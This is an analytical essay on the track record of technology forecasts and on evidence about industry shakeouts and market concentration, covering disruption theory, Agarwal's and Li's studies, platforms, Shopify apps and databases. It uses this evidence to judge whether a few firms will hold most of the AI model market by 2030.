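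Mullins compared these results with random guessing, which the team estimated would succeed 21 percent of the time, assuming that every event happens within 59 years and is equally likely in each year. Mullins concluded that all the methods beat guessing, but the expert opinions succeeded only 17 percent of the time after the team removed a few outliers. The statistical test showed only that they weren't significantly worse than guessing. The overall success rate of 35 percent is more convincing evidence that forecasts beat guessing, if one accepts the baseline.

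Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that the random-guess baselines in this study and the earlier one are unconvincing, and that he learned little of value from past long-range forecasts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often nobody planned to check their predictions, so they had little incentive to be accurate.

### Lenient marking

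Kott and Perconti reached much higher figures. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts, with at least four scoring each one, and could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a forecast that was half true.

A technology counted as available if any developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally, regardless of how many armies had bought it or whether it had arrived well before 2020. This is a reasonable way to assess military technology, because armies may not buy a weapon until they need it. But it is a much easier test than predicting the year of arrival to within 30 percent.

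The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also found that 66 of the 81 forecasts (81 percent) were at least half true. Without the seven that were exactly half true, the share is 73 percent. Their most generous measure counted any forecast that pointed to an area where research had made significant advances and was still active, and 72 forecasts (89 percent) met it. A forecast could meet this measure and still be wrong, as a 1970 prediction of commercial fusion power by 2000 would.

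| Study | Who marked the forecasts | What counted as correct | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, forecasts over ten years ahead | Analysts checking published records | Event within 30 percent of the predicted time | 14 |
| Mullins, all subjects | Analysts checking published records | Same | 35 |
| Mullins, technology only | Analysts checking published records | Same | 37 |
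| Albright | Eight technologists and futurists | Average mark of 2 or better out of 5 | About 45 |
| Kott and Perconti | Ten Army scientists | More than half true | 73 |
| Kott and Perconti | Ten Army scientists | Average mark, with partial credit | 76 |
| Kott and Perconti | Ten Army scientists | At least half true | 81 |
| Kott and Perconti | The two authors | Still a promising area of research | 89 |

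Kott and Perconti were strict in removing the forecasters' caveats, so "It is possible, if research succeeds" became a plain statement that the technology would exist. On the other hand, both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, and they argue that such forecasts can help managers decide what research to fund. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information technologies scored higher. In their study, forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

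Vague wording also raises scores. In 1964 Gordon and Helmer's panel predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet could have fulfilled this forecast in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The panel also predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had existed since 1942, so Mullins's analysts assumed they must have misunderstood the forecast.

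Judges who already know the outcome can easily choose the interpretation that fits it. Mullins's team judged that 41 percent of the forecasts they checked needed a moderate amount or a lot of interpretation. Albright's judges disagreed most about ambiguous items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. "AI will go the way of the cloud" is even more ambiguous because it could refer to the number of suppliers or to lock-in.

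Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be more generous still. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reported that 115 of his 147 predictions (78 percent) were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. Including those 12 gives the often-repeated figure of 86 percent. A sceptical reader who checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions accepted only 7 percent.

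These percentages also leave out the technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a serious limitation, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may be as badly off as one that prepares for a weapon that never arrives. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, did look for such omissions by comparing the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's *Technology Review* with technologies that later had large markets. Only four of the magazine's picks had sales above $10 billion, while eight technologies it had not picked did, three of them with sales above $100 billion.

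The magazine had picked a third of the 12 technologies with large markets. Funk thinks it put too much emphasis on scientific breakthroughs and the idea that they lead directly to products. Sales are a tougher measure than whether a technology exists, and more relevant to investors, but some of the magazine's picks may just need more time.

### Forecasting which platform would win

Nearly all of these forecasts were about whether, and sometimes when, a technology would arrive, and hardly any were about which companies would dominate it. One of the few forecasts of industry structure that included a date and numbers was about the smartphone market.

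In February 2011 Nokia announced that it would replace Symbian, its own operating system, with Microsoft's Windows Phone. Symbian ran on more of the smartphones sold in 2010 than any other system. Over the next two months the market research firms IDC and Gartner each published forecasts for 2015, and both expected the deal to make Microsoft a major supplier of smartphone operating systems.

| Operating system | Share of sales, 2010 (percent) | Gartner's forecast for 2015 | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Actual share, 2015 (approximate) |
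|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android (Google) | 23 | 49 | 45 | 81 |
| iOS (Apple) | 16 | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Windows (Microsoft) | 4 | 20 | 21 | 2 |
| BlackBerry | 16 | 11 | 14 | Under 1 |
| Symbian (Nokia) | 38 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Approximate HHI | 2,500 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 6,800 |

Both firms correctly predicted that Android would lead and Symbian would disappear, and they were almost exactly right about Apple. But they expected four significant operating systems, and there were two. Their forecasts implied a market about as concentrated as one with three equal firms, but the actual figure was closer to one and a half.

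The forecasts were still better than assuming that the 2010 shares would last. Gartner's errors across the five systems add up to about 60 percentage points and IDC's to about 70, compared with about 115 for that assumption. But both forecasts were wrong about whether the market would tip towards one system.

The forecasters seem to have assumed that Nokia's customers would stay with it when it switched to Windows. Network effects probably worked against that, because developers wrote apps for the systems with the most users, and people bought phones that had the apps they wanted. Gartner and IDC worked from similar data and had just seen the same announcement, so they could easily make the same mistake, which made their agreement weak evidence that they were right.

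Phone manufacturing was much less concentrated than operating systems, because dozens of manufacturers sold Android phones. By most estimates, Apple earned most of the industry's profits with about a sixth of sales, which even a perfect forecast of operating-system shares would not have revealed.

### Disruptive innovation

Some forecasters rely on a pattern they believe many industries follow, instead of one or two past cases. The best known is disruptive innovation, which Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen set out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In his theory, a newcomer offers a simpler, cheaper product that the leading companies' best customers don't want. The leaders ignore it, the product improves, and the newcomer eventually takes over the main market. Christensen developed the idea mainly from the hard disk industry of the 1970s and 1980s.

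The theory appeals to people who expect open-weight models to overtake closed ones, and Sernau's 2023 memo at Google followed much the same logic.

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory against its own examples for MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). Christensen had argued that statistical tests were too crude and that detailed case histories supported him. King and Baatartogtokh therefore took all 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Michael Raynor. They identified four elements of the theory:

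1. The leading companies are steadily improving their products.
2. The improvements go beyond what customers need, which the theory calls overshoot.
3. The leaders are capable of responding to the newcomer but fail to do so.
4. The leaders flounder as a result.

The researchers then surveyed and interviewed about 80 experts on the industries involved. More than half were academics, and the others were financial analysts, people who had written industry histories and people who had worked in the industries, according to King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. The interviewers did not mention disruption until the end, to avoid influencing the answers. They explained that "floundered" could mean losing significant market share. When experts on the same case disagreed about whether an element was present, the researchers counted it as present, which favoured the theory.

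| Element | Cases that showed it, out of 77 | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders were improving their products | 53 | 69 |
| Improvements overshot customers' needs | 17 | 22 |
| Leaders were capable of responding | 47 | 61 |
| Leaders floundered | 48 | 62 |
| All four | 7 | 9 |

Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting software QuickBooks were among the cases that fitted well. Seven cases had all four elements, only slightly more than the roughly four or five expected by chance if the elements were unrelated.

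Overshoot was the rarest element. Asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before endoscopy arrived, one expert wondered whether that would mean too little risk of death. The experts said overshoot was infrequent even in computing, where King and Baatartogtokh had expected it to be common. As local computer networks got faster, for example, customers found ways to use the extra capacity.

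One argument that AI models will become commodities is that customers will stop paying extra for the best model in a growing share of uses, as Narayanan and Kapur expect. This amounts to predicting overshoot, where products improve beyond what customers need. That may happen, but customers in earlier computing markets often found uses for better products, and AI customers could do the same by giving models longer and harder tasks.

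The other elements often failed for reasons that had little to do with complacent managers. Local butchers had used the same tools for decades before the big meatpacking companies arrived, so there was no steady improvement. Accreditation limited how much of a course American law schools could teach online. Automated credit scoring helped existing lenders instead of displacing them.

King and Baatartogtokh suggest other explanations for what happened. Two of them bear directly on industry structure, and both could hold even if the leading firms saw the threat coming. In at least 40 percent of cases, changing conditions had made large scale more valuable, which left room for fewer companies. Railways, for example, let a few big meatpackers supply much of the country. In at least 30 percent, a new opportunity attracted so many newcomers that some were bound to find a better business model than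 the older firms had, as happened with fast food after the US built its highways.

The survey is a better test of whether the theory describes its own examples than of whether it predicts outcomes. To test prediction, researchers would need to identify industries with the first three elements before anyone knew the outcomes, then check whether leaders there floundered more often than leaders elsewhere. Christensen and Raynor chose the 77 cases to illustrate disruption, so the 62 percent rate at which leaders floundered is not a base rate for industries in general. It is presumably too high, because a book about disruption has little reason to include leaders who faced no threat.

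### Christensen's own forecasts

Christensen also used the theory to make predictions, and some were wrong. In 1995 he and Joseph Bower wrote that disk drive companies were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drives, just as earlier companies had ignored previous smaller formats. They expected new competitors to displace companies that stuck with 2.5-inch drives. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and they replied that he was making the mistake they had warned against. Marks was right, since by 2015 the industry was dominated by 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives and nobody made 1.8-inch drives.

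This is an unusually good test of forecasting by analogy because the old and new cases came from the same industry, the one that had inspired the theory, and Christensen knew its history as well as anyone. The 1.8-inch drive resembled earlier formats, but the similarities were not enough to produce the same outcome.

In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would disrupt X-rays and other imaging that uses radiation. Instead, radiation imaging improved quickly, MRI arrived, and ultrasound remained a tool for more specialized uses such as prenatal care. The head of medical imaging at a large US hospital told King and Baatartogtokh that ultrasound had no chance of taking over in the foreseeable future. Disruption theory assumes that the older technology will at some point stop being worth improving, but radiation imaging kept improving.

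In 2007, Christensen also expected the iPhone to fail. King recounts that Christensen later called it disruptive after all, but to personal computers instead of phones. If a theory's author can change which market it applies to after the result is known, the theory is very hard to prove wrong.

Critics chose these examples, so a fair hit rate would have to count every dated prediction Christensen made. The failures do show that his theory can lead even an expert to a confident but wrong prediction.

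### The defenders and Raynor's experiment

The theory's supporters object to the survey. In Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of responses in the same journal, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School complains that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. He also says that the theory has more than four elements and that more than 40 articles had already tested or challenged it.

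The complaint about the number of experts is partly fair. With roughly one expert per case, one person's opinion could decide whether an industry had overshot its customers' needs. But for overshoot to have occurred in most cases, the experts would have to have missed it in at least 22. The objection that the theory has more elements doesn't help the theory much either, because requiring a case to match more elements cannot increase the number of cases that match them all.

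King and Baatartogtokh say that only a few of the earlier articles tested the theory quantitatively, and that those tests failed to confirm it. They still consider the theory a useful warning that managers can overlook a threat, but say it doesn't predict what most companies will do.

Raynor offered more direct evidence that disruption theory can predict which businesses survive. In *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011), he described experiments in which MBA students read about new businesses that Intel had started and predicted which ones would survive. Students who had learned the theory were up to 50 percent more accurate than those who had not. That is a relative improvement, such as from 40 to 60 percent correct, and "up to" means it was the best result among several comparisons.

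The experiment has an important advantage over the survey, because the students made predictions and Raynor could compare them with a group that did not use the theory. It is still a narrow test. King calls research on Intel's ventures the closest Christensen and his co-authors have come to a quantitative study, but thinks it might support only the idea that companies do better when they improve on what they already do. If so, the students could have done just as well with the simpler rule of backing ventures that suited Intel's existing business.

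The students were also predicting whether individual projects inside one large company would survive. Intel could keep a venture going or shut it down for its own reasons, whereas an independent AI lab has to keep persuading customers and investors. And a method that predicted which Intel projects would survive still would not show how many companies a new market can support.

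## How often new industries consolidate: evidence from large samples

To learn how many companies a new market tends to support, researchers have to count companies in markets that consolidated and in markets that didn't. Most forecasts about AI instead rely on a few well-known industries, which are weak evidence even when they all support the same conclusion.

If a forecaster looks at four industries and all four became oligopolies, the true share of new industries that do so could still be much lower than 100 percent. If it were 40 percent, four industries drawn at random would all be oligopolies about 2.6 percent of the time (0.4⁴). A 95 percent confidence interval excludes rates that would produce such an extreme result less than 2.5 percent of the time, so here it runs from about 40 to 100 percent. The forecaster would need 17 oligopolies in a row to raise the bottom of the interval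 above 80 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the forecaster drew the four industries at random, but people pick the ones they have heard of. Those are more likely to be industries that consolidated, which usually have a few famous companies, while fragmented industries may have none. The interval therefore understates the real uncertainty.

### Counting producers

Most later work on this question builds on a 1982 study by the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper. They followed 46 new products from their first commercial sale and counted the US firms that made each one. At first there were usually only two or three producers. Then many firms entered, the number levelled off, and it later fell for several years, a period called the shakeout, before settling at a lower level. Gort and Klepper counted a firm as leaving when it stopped making the product, even if it went on making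 other things.

They attributed the pattern to changes in where useful knowledge comes from. Early on, outsiders know things that existing producers don't, so entry is profitable. Later, the producers' accumulated experience matters more, entry slows, and the less efficient firms have to leave. Amodei makes much the same argument about why even a rich newcomer would struggle to catch up with the leading AI labs.

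*Evolutionary trends of industry variables* (Agarwal, 1998) extended the counts to 1991, using a trade directory, the Thomas Register of American Manufacturers. Agarwal dropped 15 of the 46 products, some because the directory's listings had gaps (computers and nylon) and others because the product had disappeared (DDT) or belonged in a broader group (penicillin, which she counted under antibiotics). She added contact lenses and video cassette recorders, for a total of 33.

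For 25 of the 33 products, or 76 percent, the fitted curve for the number of producers rose and then fell. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 58 to 89 percent, much narrower than it would be with only four cases. The number of electric shaver producers also peaked, but so early that the fitted curve missed it. For the other seven products, including ball-point pens, gas turbines and heat pumps, the number of producers had not peaked by the end of the data.

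Agarwal also lists the age at which each product had the most producers. Among the 26 products with a peak, the median age was 25 years. Nuclear reactors peaked at 11 years and outboard motors at 53. Only two products, electric shavers and freezers, had peaked by their tenth year. If the market for access to language models began in 2020, when OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, it will be in its tenth year in 2030. So anyone who uses the 76 percent figure in a forecast for 2030 is relying on a rate that mostly describes much older industries.

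Agarwal's measure is also easy to meet, since even a modest decline after the peak produces the curve. And firms can leave for reasons unrelated to a few leaders taking over. Some makers of oxygen tents, for example, may have left because they lost their customers.

Klepper and Miller (1995), in *Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United States in New Manufactured Products*, used a stricter definition of a shakeout, a fall of 50 percent or more in the number of producers. They traced entry and exit for 16 major manufactured products from commercial inception to 1980, and describe shakeouts on this scale as common in new manufacturing industries. They found that entry dropped sharply during a shakeout, while the exit rate held steady or rose. An early sign of a shakeout in AI would therefore be a lack of new model developers, which is easier to miss than a wave of bankruptcies.

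Some of the best-known research on shakeouts cannot show how often industries consolidate, because it covers only industries that did. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, studied automobiles, tires, televisions and penicillin, four US industries they chose because each had gone through a sharp shakeout. That was a sensible way to investigate causes. They concluded that no single invention or winning design set off the shakeouts, and that some early entrants built up a growing lead through continued innovation.

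### Tires, and what a count of firms leaves out

The tire industry had one of the most dramatic shakeouts on record. According to Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, the United States had 157 makers of car tires in 1917. Another 249 firms entered over the next five years, and the number of makers peaked at 278 in 1922. It fell to 122 by 1929, although output had kept growing, and to 49 by 1950. More than half of the firms that entered during the rush lasted less than five years.

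Buenstorf and Klepper attribute both the rush of new firms and the shakeout to the cord tire, a better kind of tire. In 1917 it accounted for 10 percent of sales and only ten firms made it. Its prospects were uncertain, so newcomers could take a chance on it while some established firms held back. By 1925 nearly all tires were cord tires. The largest firms could spread the cost of research over more sales, so they gained the most from improving the cord tire. A new type of AI model could likewise attract many startups and still strengthen the leading firms.

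The number of firms is a misleading guide to the tire industry's structure, because four companies (U.S. Rubber, Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone) dominated it from the start, even in 1922, when they had more than 270 competitors. Their combined share rose during the 1920s and reached 79 percent in 1931. So the shakeout mostly removed small firms from a market that was already concentrated. In 1922, someone could have predicted that a few firms would hold most of the tire market without predicting a shakeout.

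### How soon a shakeout comes

AI is changing much faster than zippers or paint did, so its shakeout might come sooner. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, found some support for this in Gort and Klepper's data. Shakeouts tended to come earlier for products with faster price declines, which they took as a sign of rapid technological progress.

Jovanovic and Tse's explanation is that firms often leave when their equipment needs replacing. Until then, a firm may as well keep using the machines it has already paid for. When better machines make the old ones uneconomic, the owner has to decide whether to invest again, and some don't. Faster progress makes that decision come sooner. They tested the idea on airlines, which have good equipment records. In the United States, the planes of airlines that were about to close averaged 17 years old, compared with 10.4 for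 the survivors. An AI lab faces the same decision every time it has to pay for a new model to replace its last one.

The evidence for a relationship between prices and shakeouts comes from eight products, the only ones for which Gort and Klepper had reported both when the shakeout happened and the price history up to it. Jovanovic and Tse fitted a curve with one free parameter to these eight. The table compares each industry's actual age when its shakeout began with the age on their curve, which I calculated from their equation. The last column uses another measure they tried, the time from the takeoff in entry to the middle of the shakeout.

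| Product | Price fall per year (percent) | Actual age at shakeout (years) | Age on the fitted curve | Takeoff to mid-shakeout (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 57 | 7 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Fluorescent lamps | 21 | 2 | 11 | 2.5 |
| DDT | 20 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Styrene | 6 | 31 | 27 | 12 |
| Electric shavers | 5 | 8 | 31 | 5.5 |
| Televisions | 5 | 33 | 31 | 8 |
| Zippers | 4 | 63 | 37 | 38 |
| Phonograph records | 3 | 36 | 46 | 8.5 |

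The curve accounts for about half of the variation. It is close for televisions and DDT but wrong by more than 20 years for shavers and zippers. The starting point also matters a lot, since counting from the takeoff cuts the wait for phonograph records from 36 years to 8.5. Counting this way allowed Jovanovic and Tse to include 16 products. Streptomycin still took 22 years on this measure, although its price fell by 31 percent a year.

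According to Goldstein and Salib, the cost of training an AI model to a given standard halves every eight months, a fall of about 65 percent a year. If prices fall that fast too, the curve puts the shakeout a little under five years after the first sales, or around 2025. But no product in the table had such a steep decline, and that end of the curve depends almost entirely on penicillin. This evidence suggests that AI might consolidate earlier than Agarwal's median of 25 years, but it is too thin to predict the year.

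### Lasers

Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper (2014), in *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution*, found that the number of US laser producers rose steadily for the industry's first 35 years, then fell steadily even though output kept growing. Buenstorf and Klepper report that the number halved within about ten years.

The laser industry took decades to consolidate because it was made up of many small markets. A laser for surgery could not replace one for cutting steel, so a specialist in one kind faced little competition from a large firm making another. Then a more versatile type of laser began to compete in several of these markets at once, and they merged into one big enough to make heavy spending on research worthwhile. Firms that could afford the research grew, and many others left.

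Forecasters can use lasers to argue for or against consolidation in AI. A general-purpose model has the kind of versatility that ended the laser industry's long expansion, since the same model can write code and summarize contracts. That suggests the AI market starts at the stage the laser industry reached after 35 years. But if hospitals and banks come to need specialized models that can't stand in for one another, the market may split into niches, each with room for its own suppliers.

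The laser industry also shows that the number of shakeouts found depends on when industries are surveyed. A survey in the laser industry's thirtieth year would have listed it as a clear case of no shakeout.

### The Census Bureau's count

All of these studies begin with a list of products that somebody chose. In *Industry Shakeouts after an Innovation Breakthrough* (2024), a working paper for the US Census Bureau's Center for Economic Studies, Xiaoyang Li instead used data to identify the industries and concluded that shakeouts are the exception.

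Li's method uses net entry, the number of firms entering an industry minus the number leaving. When net entry stays unusually high for that industry over a sustained period, Li treats this as the sign of a technological breakthrough. For example, if the number of firms in a hypothetical industry usually grew by 2 percent a year and then grew by 10 percent a year for several years, the method would probably identify a breakthrough. Li then checks whether the number of firms fell afterwards. The breakthroughs found this way match well-documented ones, and the method works for any industry, including those no historian has written about.

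The older result could have come from choosing well-known cases. In a hypothetical set of 100 new industries, 30 have a shakeout. Half of those 30 become famous because they produce household names, but only 5 of the other 70 become famous. A researcher who studies the 20 famous industries will find that 15 of them, or 75 percent, had a shakeout. That is almost exactly Agarwal's rate, even though only 30 percent of all the industries had one.

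This explanation fits Klepper and Simons's four industries better than Agarwal's 33 products. Few people have heard of beta-ray gauges or polariscopes, yet both peaked and declined. Gort and Klepper studied only products from major innovations, but fame alone probably can't explain the whole gap between 76 percent and "the exception".

The two studies also cover different periods and kinds of business. Agarwal's products are manufactured goods, mostly dating from before 1960, while Li's evidence covers the whole US economy over roughly the past forty years. Li suggests that breakthroughs in that period mostly happened in industries where large firms have little cost advantage and experience gives only a modest head start, so small firms can survive.

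But a forty-year window may be too short. Of Agarwal's 26 products with a peak, 16 reached it after their twentieth year. An industry whose breakthrough came around 2005 could easily still have a shakeout ahead. Li counts from the surge in entry rather than the first sale, which shortens the time to a shakeout, but some of the industries without a shakeout may just have a late one, as lasers did.

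Li's method also has a selection effect, because it counts an industry only if many firms entered it. If a new technology is so expensive that only three or four companies try to supply it, there is no surge of entrants to detect, so the most concentrated new industries may be missing from the sample. In AI, a surge in firms building applications would show up clearly, while the few companies that train frontier models would barely affect the count. Li's result is therefore a better guide to the application layer than to the model layer, where fixed costs are much higher.

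*Technology-Driven Market Concentration through Idea Allocation* (2025), another Census Bureau working paper, finds that concentration itself has fallen in the United States when revolutionary technologies have arrived since the 1980s. It uses a measure of how novel new technologies are to separate periods with breakthroughs from those without. In breakthrough periods, more inventors start their own firms instead of joining existing ones. But in the older studies' account, many firms also enter before any leave, so an early fall in concentration, like the one Du found among sellers of language models, fits both accounts.

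### Platforms

AI models are also platforms, in the sense that other companies build products on them. In a study published in 2019, Annabelle Gawer, David Yoffie and Michael Cusumano examined how platforms fared from 1995 to 2015. According to a summary by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, they found 43 successful platform companies in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, and 209 platforms that had failed. The failures had lasted 4.9 years on average, and half had lasted three years or less.

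The 17 percent success rate (43 of 252) isn't a base rate, because the successes came from a list of giant companies and the failures from a separate search. The list leaves out platforms that survived as medium-sized businesses, and the search missed failures that nobody noticed.

Innovation platforms succeeded more often than transaction platforms. Transaction platforms, such as online marketplaces, connect buyers and sellers. Innovation platforms, such as operating systems, give other companies something to build on, as AI models do. The study counted 25 successes and 174 failures among transaction platforms, a success rate of 13 percent, and 18 successes and 21 failures among innovation platforms, a rate of 46 percent. It classed another 14 failures as hybrids. The same problems with the sample apply, but they would have to be much worse for one type than for the other to produce a gap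 that large.

We can't work out how many platforms survive in each market from their success rate alone. The 43 winners could each have had a market to themselves, or they could have shared 14 markets in groups of about three. The failure rate matters to a startup deciding whether to launch a platform, but forecasting industry structure requires knowing how the survivors were distributed across markets.

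Video game consoles had strong network effects, but no single company came to dominate the market. *Digital platforms*, Eastwood's article for MIT Sloan, relays the explanation from Cusumano's work. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft all sold their consoles at close to cost and charged game developers for access. Because the consoles were cheap, many players bought more than one, so developers could afford to make their games for more than one.

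Eastwood lists this as an example of platform pricing going wrong. From outside, it is a market with three large suppliers, the structure Amodei expects for AI. The cause, multihoming, is also common among companies that buy access to AI models.

### Shopify's app categories

The best data on many software markets at once come from Shopify, whose software runs online shops. Merchants add functions such as chat windows or customer reviews by installing apps, mostly from other companies. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (Assabese, Celis and Destefanis, 2026) treats each category of app as a separate market. It calculates the HHI of each of the 55 categories with at least 20 apps in use, based on how many shops used each app in September 2025.

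Eleven categories, or 20 percent, were highly concentrated, with an HHI of 2,500 or more. The leading app in each had between 46 and 82 percent of installations. Most of the other categories had several serious competitors. Sixteen were moderately concentrated, and 28, just over half of the total, had an HHI below 1,500.

The one-fifth share depends on the threshold. Assabese and colleagues report that 19 of the 55 categories, or 35 percent, would count as highly concentrated under the current U.S. threshold of 1,800.

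They also had weekly data on 7,708 apps going back to 2019. Over seven years, the leading app changed in 92 percent of categories. In 44 of the 50 categories they tested for the effects of timing, later apps were growing faster than early ones. But early apps were more likely to keep growing if they were among the leaders. Of those in their category's top five, 54 percent were still gaining installations, compared with 25 percent of the rest.

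Shopify competes in some app categories, and this changed their structure. Chat apps had been getting less concentrated for more than two years until Shopify relaunched its own chat app, Shopify Inbox, in 2021. By 2025 Inbox had 68 percent of the category. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are in a similar position when they sell their own AI models on clouds that also carry other developers' models.

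The data come from scanning shops' websites, which misses apps that work in the background, and an installation of a free app counts as much as one of an expensive app. Two of the three researchers work for Judge.me, whose app leads the product reviews category with 48 percent of installations, so they have an interest in finding that these markets remain open to competition. The most important difference from AI models is cost. A small team can build a Shopify app, which is probably why the larger categories had more competitors and were less concentrated. If the cost of competing rises with market size, as it seems to in AI, that relationship may not hold.

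### One question, several reference classes

Each of these sets of cases could serve as a reference class for the question "Will three firms hold most of the model market in 2030?" So that the question can be scored, "most" here means more than half of what customers worldwide pay to use AI models that year.

| Reference class | What the researchers counted | Result | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
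| Four famous industries, all oligopolies | Whether a few firms ended up with the market | 4 of 4 | Yes, with an interval from 40 to 100 percent |
| Agarwal's products, at any age | Number of producers | 25 of 33 rose, then fell | None |
| Agarwal's products, by their tenth year | Number of producers | 2 of 33 had peaked | None |
| Li's breakthrough industries | Number of firms | Shakeouts are the exception | None |
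| Yoffie, Gawer and Cusumano's platforms | Companies that succeeded or failed | 43 of 252 succeeded | None |
| Video consoles | Whether one firm dominated | Three firms, none dominant | Yes, but only one case |
| Shopify app categories | Share of installations | Top five apps average 71 percent | Yes in at least 44 percent of categories |

Four of the seven rows can't show how often new industries consolidate because the researchers counted firms instead of measuring market shares. These four include the largest and most careful historical samples.

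The Shopify figure has to be calculated, because the study gives shares for the leading app and the top five but not for the top three. The second and third apps must together hold at least half of the combined share of the second to fifth. In the average category the leader had 33 percent and the top five had 71 percent, so the top three had at least 33 + (71 − 33)/2, or 52 percent. The same calculation, using the lowest shares in each band the study reports, shows that the top three had more than half in at least 24 of the 55 categories. The true number is probably higher.

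The shakeout studies can inform the forecast only with an added assumption about how shakeouts relate to market shares. Suppose three firms hold most of the market in 80 percent of industries that have had a shakeout. The chance that three firms will hold most of the AI market is then 0.8 times the chance of a shakeout by 2030, plus the chance of no shakeout times the rate at which three firms hold most of a market without one. The table uses three values for that last rate, and the middle one is the Shopify minimum, 44 percent. For Li's result, "the exception", I have assumed 30 percent.

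| Chance of a shakeout by 2030 | Three firms lead anyway in 20 percent of cases | In 44 percent | In 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 percent (Agarwal, by the tenth year) | 24 | 46 | 80 |
| 30 percent (assumed for Li) | 38 | 55 | 80 |
| 76 percent (Agarwal, at any age) | 66 | 71 | 80 |

The estimated probability of a concentrated market ranges from 24 to 80 percent, and it depends as much on the assumption in the columns as on the choice of study. In the left-hand column, Agarwal's overall rate gives almost three times the probability that the rate by the tenth year does, although both come from the same 33 products. In the right-hand column, the choice of study makes no difference because the market is assumed to be concentrated with or without a shakeout.

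Tires belong in the right-hand column, and AI models may too. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so the largest could hold most of the revenue while hundreds of small developers survive. If so, the probability is well above half, and the number of developers that fail by 2030 hardly affects it. If cheap models just behind the frontier take much of the revenue instead, a column further to the left fits better, and the timing of a shakeout matters. The large samples can't settle which view is right, because they cover the number of firms over decades but rarely include market shares.

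## Databases and cloud computing: what was predicted and what happened

Unlike most industries in the large samples, databases and cloud computing have figures for market shares and profits, as well as forecasts published before the outcome was known. Forecasters who expect AI to consolidate often cite these two markets, partly because vendors in both sell mainly to companies.

### How SQL became a common language

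A relational database keeps records in tables. A shop might have one table of customers and another of orders, with a customer number in both so the system can match each order to a customer. Edgar Codd of IBM proposed the design in 1970.

In older database systems, such as IBM's IMS, records formed a tree, and programmers had to specify a route through it. *What Goes Around Comes Around* (Stonebraker and Hellerstein, 2005) describes one drawback: engineers could not reorganize the storage to make it faster without also changing the programs that used it. After IMS, IBM researchers developed SQL, which lets a programmer describe the result, such as total orders for each customer in Leeds, and leaves the database to work out how to find it. The US standards body ANSI adopted SQL as a standard in 1986, and all the main vendors came to support it.

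Customers still found it hard to change supplier. The SQL standard covers the core of the language, but vendors have added many features beyond it. Oracle and Microsoft, for instance, each have their own language for programs that run inside the database. Stonebraker and Pavlo (2024), in *What Goes Around Comes Around... And Around*, note that the leading relational products can all search text but use different commands to do it. A company that switches has to rewrite many of its queries, test them and move its records without losing any.

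Amazon competes with Oracle in selling databases, so it had good reasons to switch quickly. Yet its consumer business did not turn off its last Oracle database until October 2019, after moving 75 petabytes of data out of nearly 7,500 Oracle databases. Many companies never replace their old databases. Stonebraker and Pavlo say that plenty of IMS databases are still running because replacing them is expensive and risky, although no start-up would choose IMS today.

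### The systems that were supposed to replace it

Object databases were the first big challenge to relational databases. Many programs handle data as nested objects, such as an order that contains its items, and from the late 1980s vendors argued that databases should store them that way instead of splitting them between tables. In 1990 Michael Stonebraker, who had led the development of the relational systems Ingres and Postgres, and other researchers replied that new systems should extend the relational design and keep SQL, which they called "intergalactic dataspeak".

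They were right. Relational vendors added ways to define new types of data, and object databases never won more than a small market. In 2005, Stonebraker and Hellerstein concluded that the extended relational design had beaten every rival. They also correctly predicted that databases built around XML, a then popular text format, would not replace it.

The next challenge came from web companies, whose traffic had outgrown what relational databases of the 2000s could spread across many machines. Dozens of new systems adopted the label NoSQL. Their vendors told developers that SQL was slow and that most applications could do without strict transactions, which guarantee that a group of changes either all happen or all fail. (A bank transfer needs this, so that money cannot leave one account without reaching the other.)

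Stonebraker and Pavlo describe how the NoSQL vendors backed down. By the end of the 2010s almost every NoSQL system had a version of SQL, and MongoDB, the most popular of them, added one to its cloud service in 2021. Many also added strict transactions. In 2016 the SQL standard added support for JSON, the format in which many NoSQL systems stored their records. The two kinds of product have become so similar that Stonebraker and Pavlo expect them to be effectively identical soon.

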